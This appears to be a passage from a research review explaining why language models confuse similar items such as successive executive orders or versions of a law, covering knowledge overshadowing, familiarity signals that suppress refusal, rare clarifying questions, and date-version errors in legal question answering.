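Nobody can count every way real text expresses a fact, so Zhang and colleagues built statements from randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, holding each at 5 while they changed something else. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers say they trained all of them from scratch, but their appendix also mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data, so some of the larger models may have started from their released weights. R rose roughly in line with the logarithms of P, L and model size.

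They then tested whether the fitted equations could predict error rates in ordinary language. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about times, places, gender, negation and other topics, again with one answer more frequent than the other. In one example, five statements about different events had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". The predicted rates differed from the observed rates by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the observed rate were 50%.

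The law cannot hold at every ratio, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100%. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that introduced the phenomenon, measured R for Llama-2-7B on synthetic statements. R was 78.5% at a ratio of 10:1 and 100% at 100:1.

The design also differs from the case of two executive orders because its frequent set contains many different distinguishing tokens that all lead to the same answer. At a ratio of 100:1, a model that ignores those tokens and always gives the frequent answer is right 100 times out of 101. Articles about Executive Order 14110 instead repeat one number, which trains a model to connect that number with the order's contents. Overshadowing between two orders may therefore be weaker than in the synthetic tests, though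 it may be stronger where articles leave out the number and write only "the AI executive order".

The evidence from a model's original training is weaker. Both papers probed OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public, and compared its answers with the number of mentions in that text. When asked for "outstanding male nurses", the model gave names that included a footballer and a woman, and the training text mentioned female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones. But the researchers present only five such prompts, and for one of them, about female AI scientists, they found no mentions of the rarer combination. The model may have failed on that prompt because it knew too little to answer, rather than because it suppressed something it knew.

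To explain the law, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on how well a model generalises from the frequent statements it has seen to other frequent statements. The bound tightens as m and L grow. They argue that the same generalisation then extends wrongly to rare statements. Their argument gives a reason for the direction of the effect, but the bound covers only frequent statements and does not imply a logarithm. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a compatible account from 2025, in which false statements arise when dominant associations outweigh faithful ones.

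### The length ratio of a question about an executive order

If each word and the question mark count as one token and the number splits into "141" and "79", the question "What does Executive Order 14179 on AI call for?" has 11 tokens. The same question about Order 14110 differs only in the second token of the number, so L = 11 / 1 = 11 for this pair.

Putting "Trump's" before "Executive Order" adds two tokens, the name and the possessive ending. Only the name distinguishes the order from Biden's, so L falls to 13 / 2 = 6.5. Adding "of January 23, 2025" adds six tokens, if "2025" splits into "202" and "5". Three of these tokens (the month, the day and the last digit of the year) differ from those in the date of Order 14110, October 30, 2023. The table repeats the calculation for Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025.

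| Words added to the question | Total tokens | L against 14110 | L against 14365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 / 1 = 11 | 11 / 2 = 5.5 |
| "Trump's" | 13 | 13 / 2 = 6.5 | 13 / 2 = 6.5 |
| "of January 23, 2025" | 17 | 17 / 4 = 4.25 | 17 / 4 = 4.25 |
| Both | 19 | 19 / 5 = 3.8 | 19 / 4 = 4.75 |

According to the law, each halving of L lowers R by the same amount, and a drop in L from 11 to 3.8 is about one and a half halvings. A clue is useful only if the likely rival does not share it, so the president's name helps only against another president's order. Against order 14365, the name just lengthens the shared text and raises L from 5.5 to 6.5.

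Applying the law in this way is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied L in the training statements, while a user can change only the question. Zhang and colleagues did lengthen a question in one case study with GPT-4o. When they asked briefly about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model put the chance of finding it alive at 0%. When they described the box at greater length and still listed a dead cat among its contents, the model answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a living cat. Adding a date to a question about an executive order should help only if the training text often mentions that date together with the order.

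Some questions contain no distinguishing words. For example, "What is the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act?" could refer to either the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 or the amended one. The ratio L is then undefined because its denominator is zero. With no clue to use, the model may fall back on whichever version appears more often in its training text.

### Detecting an ignored word and amplifying it

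If a model is ignoring the word that distinguishes two items, removing that word should hardly change its predictions. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test. They mask one token of the prompt X at a time to produce a shortened prompt X′, and compare the probability of each plausible next word y under the two prompts:

r(y) = log [ p(y | X) / p(y | X′) ]

A value near zero means that the masked token made little difference to y, and a negative value means that y becomes more likely without it. The method adds up the negative values and compares this sum with the words that are plausible only when the token is present, which suggest that the token still has some influence.

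Their decoding method, CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), then uses the same difference to choose the next word. Suppose the question about Order 14179 has two candidate answers. One begins with "safety", for the safety reports that 14110 required, and the other with "action", for the action plan that 14179 called for. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | With "79" | Without "79" | r |
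|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| "action" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Ordinary decoding chooses "safety", which has the higher probability (0.40), while CoDA chooses "action", whose probability depends much more on the order's number. CoDA considers only words with at least 1% of the most likely word's probability, so that the subtraction doesn't promote nonsense.

The reported gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% are percentage points, and each is the best result on its test set:

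| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, synthetic statements | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs with an unusual ending | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap, documents with a replaced answer | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

All three final scores are below 50%. Only the first test contains the kind of pairs the law describes. MemoTrap instructs a model to end a familiar proverb with a different word, and NQ-Swap tests whether the model follows a document that contradicts its memory. On questions about the times of invented events, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0%, while asking the model to reason step by step lowered it by one point. CoDA had small, mixed effects on general tests. For example, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%.

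The detection step is weaker than the decoding results might suggest. It predicted hallucinations with 18% to 53% accuracy, compared with 0% to 5% when the researchers asked the model whether it was confident. Masking one token at a time could also give misleading results when a question contains several clues. If a question gives both the number and the date of an order, the date still identifies the order when the number is masked, so the predictions may barely change even though the model was using both. If two orders share a provision, the correct answer does not depend on the number, so CoDA's subtraction would in principle remove that answer's advantage over other words. Both problems are inferences from the formulas, and the published tests do not isolate them. The method also needs the probabilities of many candidate words, which users of commercial chatbots usually cannot see.

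### How overshadowing comes and goes during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on synthetic statements like those Zhang's team used. They measured the relative hallucination rate after every pass through the training data instead of only at the end. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

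Their explanation concerns the loss, the error that training reduces. At first, frequent statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's predictions on those, and the model applies their answer everywhere. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. Natural text contains far more varied facts to learn, so training may end before this correction is complete. In the experiment, more data slowed the recovery, which supports this idea.

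A higher popularity ratio made overshadowing start earlier but also end sooner. It probably ended sooner because the total amount of data was fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements and the model had fewer exceptions to learn. This is compatible with the law, which describes how strong overshadowing is when it is measured. The same ratio can give a different rate at another point in training.

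Huang and colleagues also traced the circuit responsible, meaning the small set of components and connections that most affect whether the model gives the rare answer or the frequent one. Attention heads that focus strongly on the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as overshadowing faded, and some of these heads dropped out as it grew. In one example, a head in layer 5 passed information about that token to the MLP of the same layer, and at this point the correct answer overtook the frequent one. In these terms, a model "ignores" a word when few components carry information about that word to the place where the model chooses its answer.

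In a fine-tuned model of 410 million parameters, the researchers removed less important connections until the remaining circuit gave the rare, correct answer. For one prompt, the probability of that answer's first token rose from 18% to 46%, while the probability of the frequent answer's first token fell from 37% to 4%. The weights therefore contained the knowledge even when the full model answered wrongly. But the researchers show only a few such cases and tuned the circuit separately for each prompt, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical repair.

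### Do larger models overshadow more?

The third equation of the law implies that larger models overshadow more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently, and so fold rare statements into the dominant pattern. The 2024 paper had already called this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models grow. Its results on synthetic statements give only partial support:

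| Model | Parameters | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

Within the Pythia family, a model more than 17 times as large averaged only about 5 points higher, and at a ratio of 100:1 the largest model did slightly better than the smallest. Much of the apparent effect of size comes from comparing Pythia with other families, which also differ in their original training data and methods. Huang, Yan and colleagues found that larger Pythia models showed overshadowing earlier in training but recovered faster, so how small and large models rank can depend on when training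 stops.

Studies of rare facts point the other way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and checked the details of about 8,900 answers. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(a log N + b log F + c)

Here N is the number of parameters, F is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and quality rose with each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a consistent earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

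These results limit the claim that larger models overshadow more, because a model cannot give both the right answer and the neighbour's answer to the same question. If it answers 90% of the questions about rare items correctly, its hallucination rate (HR) on them is at most 10%. The studies of rare facts do not separate near-duplicates from subjects with no close neighbour, so larger models could still overshadow more on near-duplicates.

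*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for why size helps. In its simplified model, a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, and a feature's usefulness is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A small network fills up with features of common tasks and loses whatever it learns about a rare task before the next example arrives. A large network learns the common tasks well enough that they stop producing strong updates, so it retains what it learns about rare ones. When the researchers added new tasks to the training of OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. However, the mathematics assumes that different tasks use entirely separate features, while near-duplicate items share most of theirs.

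The evidence that popularity affects conflation is much stronger than the evidence that model size does. Popular items displaced rarer ones in studies of entity linking, search, multiple-choice questions and controlled training. But none of these studies measured R in a frontier model, and the findings on rare facts make it doubtful that conflation simply grows with scale.

Greater capacity may not fully solve the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of a set of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro had stored the rare facts at nearly the same rate as the popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them directly. Such a model may well have learned what Order 14179 contains and still give the contents of Order 14110 when asked about 14179.

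## Why the model answers instead of hesitating

When a model cannot recall the facts about a lesser-known item, it usually answers anyway instead of saying so or asking which of two similar items the user means. One reason is that training rewards guessing. Another is that models seem to register whether a name is familiar, but a model can be familiar with a name without having the fact needed to answer the question.

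### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal with sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of the directions in the dictionary correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

The researchers asked Gemma 2, a Google model, for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then checked which directions were active at the last token of each name, and gave each direction a score:

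s = share of known entities where it is active − share of unknown entities where it is active

A direction that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find directions for unknown names, the researchers instead subtracted the known share from the unknown share. In both cases they chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, which ruled out directions that only detected, say, famous athletes. The best directions were in the middle layers.

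To test whether the model uses these directions, they steered it, which means adding a multiple of a direction d to the representation x while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question in a test set about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added directions were large, about twice the size of the representation itself. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

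Adding the "unknown" direction also affected recall by making the attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend less to that name. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a stronger effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Moving the representation along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%. The other models in the study also had a familiarity signal but did not refuse on their own, so Brzezinka distinguishes the signal from the policy that turns it into declining to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study centred on a Polish model, adds that a familiarity detector gives similar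 scores to invented entities and real but obscure ones. An obscure executive order could therefore score much like one that no president signed.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how familiarity leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to answer. They built an approximate copy of the network out of interpretable features and traced how the features influenced one another. When they asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model generated an apology for not being able to find such a person. A group of "can't answer" features drove the apology. Refusal was the default because features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switched that group on.

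When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall a paper, and the recognition was enough to switch off the refusal.

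Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as evidence that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often it operates. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found explains only part of the behavior.

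Other models have a different default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Every question it refused was about something after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, and nearly all the post-cutoff questions named a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and got about two thirds of them wrong.

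Kazei concludes that this Qwen model answers by default and refuses only when something in the question prompts it to, apparently a sign that the subject is too recent. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, refusing 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. The difference probably comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A model like this Qwen would probably answer without hesitation about an obscure order from before its cutoff, whether or not the name was familiar.

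Steering Qwen towards refusal also had limited effect. With strong steering, 97% of its formerly wrong answers opened with typical refusal wording, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer.

### Why near-duplicates are a hard case

Suppose a user asks what Executive Order 14179 requires, and the model's training data included a lot about AI executive orders but little about this one. The name looks familiar, so the model's tendency to refuse is weak. Once it starts answering, the answer has to include a requirement, and the model supplies one from Order 14110. This account is plausible, but some parts of it have stronger evidence than others.

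The steering experiments support the claim that familiarity suppresses refusal, but it is harder to show that a familiar name does this when the model lacks the particular fact. The Karpathy case is one example, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. The study tested Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 factual questions each and divided the wrong answers into two groups. In associated errors, the model relied heavily on what it had learned about the subject, as when it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he has strong ties. In unassociated errors, it relied little on the subject, as when it guesses a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about.

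The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. When the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of those about the least popular.

They then used AUROC to test whether detectors could tell errors from correct answers. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

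| Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection from internal states (AUROC) | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Detection from the answer's probability (AUROC) | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals after training on that type of error | 33% | 82% |

Inside the model, an error about a familiar subject looks much like correct recall. Llama was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. Afterward, it refused questions that had led to associated errors, its mistakes on familiar subjects, no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly (28% versus 29.5%).

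Part of this similarity comes from the sorting method, which defines associated errors by their reliance on the subject's name, but Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern with interventions that the sorting did not use. Their experiment still doesn't test conflation directly, because Chicago is connected to Obama himself, not to someone with a similar name.

It is less certain whether models treat a near-duplicate of a famous name as familiar. Ferrando and colleagues give examples in which a small change to a famous name activated the "unknown" direction, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song. These examples suggest that the signal can be precise, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and report no error rate for altered names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, however, the models mistook misspelled names for the famous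 ones, and two of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the made-up control names.

The signal for whether the model knows a name appears at the name's last token, which for Executive Order 14179 may be "79". If the model has learned the whole number well, it could treat "79" after "141" as a specific order that it knows or doesn't know. If it has learned only that AI executive orders have numbers like this, almost any such number could seem familiar. No experiment here shows which happens.

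A model is less likely to hesitate when two versions of a law have the same name. Its representation of a word depends only on that word and the text before it, so in the question "What is the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act as signed in December?", the words "as signed in December" can't affect the representation of "RAISE Act". A model trained only on the version passed in June will recognise the name just as well. Any hesitation about the signed version can arise only when the model processes the words after the name.

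The last step in this account, where the model fills the gap with facts about a better-known item with a similar name, rests on separate research on overshadowing. None of these studies tested the whole sequence in one model, and none used laws, bills or AI model releases. A direct test would teach a model about pairs of items with nearly identical names, withhold one fact about the rarer item in each pair, and measure both the familiarity signal and how often the model answers with the corresponding fact about the more common item.

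Asking the model which items it knows is a poor substitute for such a test. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) had models choose which of two entities they recognised better. A model's rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of 36 models knew each name, but at about 0 with the knowledge that model had itself shown. The models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew. Their answers were therefore useful for spotting fictional entities but reflected general fame, so a model could well report that it knows a famous law and be unable to recall the version in question.

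### Models notice ambiguity but rarely ask

Sometimes a question could refer to more than one item. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) studied how models respond to 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 possible readings each, and 425 were clear. The ambiguous questions included some about identity, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", where several characters have that name, and some about version, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on whether the film is from 1982, 1999 or 2014.

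The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. In one condition, they asked each model to judge whether a question was ambiguous. In the other, the model answered the question, and a separate model checked whether the response contained a request for clarification. They ran both conditions with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The table gives results for six of the models. The two columns on judgment are from the runs without passages.

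| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked for clarification of ambiguous questions, no passages | Same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
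| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

On average, the ten models asked for clarification on 1.2% of ambiguous questions without passages and 0.4% with them. Refusals were also rare. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%), so even its requests were not a response to ambiguity.

However, a model that labels a question ambiguous does not necessarily know that it is. GPT-4o gave that label to four fifths of the ambiguous questions, but also to three fifths of the clear ones. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well a model tells the questions apart, ranged from under 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better models could detect some ambiguity that their answers did not reflect, while the weaker ones mostly labelled questions ambiguous whether or not they were.

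Models were even less likely to ask for clarification when they were given retrieved passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable, which would explain the drop. But the passages also helped most models judge whether a question was ambiguous. In nine of the ten models, the gap widened between the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions that the model called ambiguous. With passages, GPT-4o called 62.4% of the ambiguous questions and 35.8% of the clear ones ambiguous, a gap of 27 points, up from 18 without them. A search-based assistant that finds an article about the RAISE Act could therefore be less likely to ask which version the user means.

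When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names, and to a lesser extent multiple versions, more often than human annotators did. They were less likely than people to notice unclear scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War means a continent or a single battle. Models therefore readily mention shared names when asked about ambiguity, but the study does not report separately how often they ask about shared names in normal use.

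The design may also have discouraged clarifying questions, since the researchers asked the models to answer and gave them a single turn. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and it is not entirely clear which ones were tested, because the paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku but one of its appendices lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### Do ambiguity and missing knowledge share a signal?

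A question about "the RAISE Act" is ambiguous even to a model that knows every version, while one about Order 14179 is clear, though the model may not know the answer. If both situations produced the same internal signal, one remedy might work for both.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-4B, with a further check in Llama-3.2-3B. They built pairs of questions that differ in one element. For ambiguity, they paired "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" with the same question without the year. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about *Pride and Prejudice* with one about an invented novel. They built a third set for harmful requests. For each type, they averaged the model's internal representations over 64 pairs and subtracted:

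abstention direction = average where it should abstain − average where it should answer

The researchers scaled each direction to length 1 and steered the model with it. Adding a direction in the middle layers could make the model abstain more, and subtracting it could make the model abstain less. One test question was "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", which does not specify the bill. The model at first confidently described a 1940 bill by Senator Robert Dole, which was wrong because Dole was a teenager that year. With the ambiguity direction added, the model asked the user which bill they meant. But adding the directions also made the model abstain more on questions it should have answered.

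The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge overlapped only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.163, compared with around 0.02 or less for random directions in this model. Steering with the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on unknown entities, but did not change its response to harmful requests. Steering with the missing-knowledge direction changed its behaviour on both ambiguous and harmful requests.

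A low cosine similarity does not prove that the mechanisms are separate. Kazei found two directions in Qwen3-1.7B that were also about 81 degrees apart, and pushing along either one made the model begin its answers with refusal wording. Different internal directions can produce the same behaviour, so the asymmetric effects are better evidence of a difference than the angle is.

Ambiguity also seems to be harder to detect in the model's internal representations than whether an entity is real. In the middle layers, questions about real and invented entities separated clearly, but ambiguous and clear questions did not. An earlier study cited by Itai and colleagues found that very few neurons carry information about ambiguity, so averaging over the whole representation could easily obscure it.

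Adjusting these signals could also affect a model's safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals of harmful requests share a dominant component. In one of Itai's examples, subtracting the direction for harmful requests made the model name an invented actress when asked about a fictional film character. Conversely, making a model less hesitant about facts could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests.

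Ambiguity and missing knowledge are thus related closely enough that changing one can affect the other, but one fix may not work for both. This conclusion rests on two small models and on test questions built the same way as those used to find the directions. The study also counted any abstention as a success, although the two problems call for different responses. When a question is ambiguous, the model should ask which item the user means or answer for each one, but a clarifying question doesn't help when the model never learned the fact.

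The two problems can also arise one after the other. A user who replies "the version signed in December" has removed the ambiguity, but the model may not know what that version contains. When Su and Cardie clarified their ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the clarified versions correctly without retrieved passages. It got every reading right for only 21% of the original questions.

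## Successive versions of laws, software and AI models

A date or version number can make a question unambiguous, but the model still has to match that date or number to the right text. Laws and software are useful for testing this because each version has a date and a record of its contents.

### German statutes before and after an amendment

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions about German federal statutes. Each question describes a case, and the date of the events determines which version of the law applies. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from pairs of successive versions, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them.

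For 115 questions, the correct answer depends on an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024, by which time the models' training data had ended. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to a notice of termination. Such objections needed a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, but an email has been enough since then. A model trained only on the earlier text will answer that the objection is invalid.

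The other 197 questions require an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful until an amendment in August 2017. Of these 197 questions, 84 also involve several provisions. One concerns an auditor whose negligence cost a company €1.2 million in 2020, when the law capped liability at €1 million. The cap has since risen to €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law will answer that the auditor owes the full €1.2 million.

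The questions about recent amendments mainly measure staleness, since the models could not have learned the new text in training. The questions about older law come closer to measuring conflation, because both texts could have been in the training data. However, the study did not check whether each model had learned the older text, so some of these errors may have occurred because the model never learned it.

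The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two RAG systems. Both RAG systems extracted the date from the question and kept only the version of the law in force on that date. One then searched that text by embedding similarity, while the other had the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. For questions about a single provision, the table below gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, followed by the share that applied the right version. The last column is for the table-of-contents system.

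| Text needed | Model | Memory only | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% / 14% | 47% / 17% | 83% / 73% |
| Newer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% / 5% | 63% / 56% | 83% / 71% |
| Older | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 35% | 47% / 45% | 73% / 48% |
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 15% | 64% / 63% | 81% / 68% |
| Older | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% / 12% | 40% / 15% | 44% / 47% |

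The outcome scores overstate the models' ability, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can get right by luck. When the models answered questions about recent amendments from memory, none of their answers had fully correct legal reasoning. ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that it was applying the superseded rule. It never refused to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions. However, the prompt had told the models to rely only on legal texts supplied to them, and this test supplied none, so the refusals are weak evidence that Claude detected a gap in its knowledge.

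Filtering by date helped most. The two RAG systems performed about equally well, and Prior and colleagues report that removing the filter substantially lowered performance on a subset of the questions, though they give no figure. Filtering requires a question with a date that a program can find and a database that records when each version was in force. Even then, the models applied the right version in at most about three quarters of their answers.

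Web search was less dependable. On questions about older law, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a 0-to-1 scale for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The researchers suspect that search engines favour current versions of statutes. In the other conditions, the difference was small and not statistically significant, so they describe their evidence for a bias towards recent law as mixed.

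### China's Civil Code and the statutes it replaced

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer bias. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 will usually apply the law in force in 2016.

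The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which cited the old statutes and half the Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score for each case is

score = provisions cited in the right version / provisions cited by the court, the model or both

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. If the model cites one correctly, cites the Civil Code version of the other and adds an irrelevant third provision, it scores 1/3.

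All nine models in the main experiment scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. The gap was smaller but still large for newer models in a supplementary test. The table shows four of the original nine models and two of the newer ones.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.020 | 0.765 |
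| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 0.323 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 0.410 | 0.682 |

Between 69% and 94% of each original model's errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse error accounted for at most 14%. The researchers counted answers that cited both versions as errors, so some of the errors in these figures may have been hedges.

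Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues showed the models the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about which law applies under given conditions. Choosing between two named laws is easier than recalling the right one, and the tests had only 50 and 16 questions. Still, the result resembles GPT-5 Nano's success at matching pairs of records.

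More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort. Qwen3-30B did better without reasoning (0.292) than with it (0.020).

Reminding the models to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied retroactively did help. The reminder gave no rule for choosing between the laws, but it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.135 to 0.474 and GPT-5.4's from 0.237 to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to 0.113. A longer hint that summarised the legal rules raised Qwen3-80B with reasoning from 0.028 to 0.512. With this hint, the correlation between models' scores on general reasoning tests and their old-law scores also rose, from below 0.2 to between 0.46 and 0.76.

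In four models that they could run themselves, the researchers also measured how undecided the model was whenever its reasoning mentioned a law or its period of validity. They used entropy, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. With the longer hint, Qwen3-30B's average entropy at these points rose from 0.315 to 0.462, and its score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that the model normally settles on the Code too quickly and that the hint makes other choices more likely. But the higher entropy does not show that the model compared the two laws.

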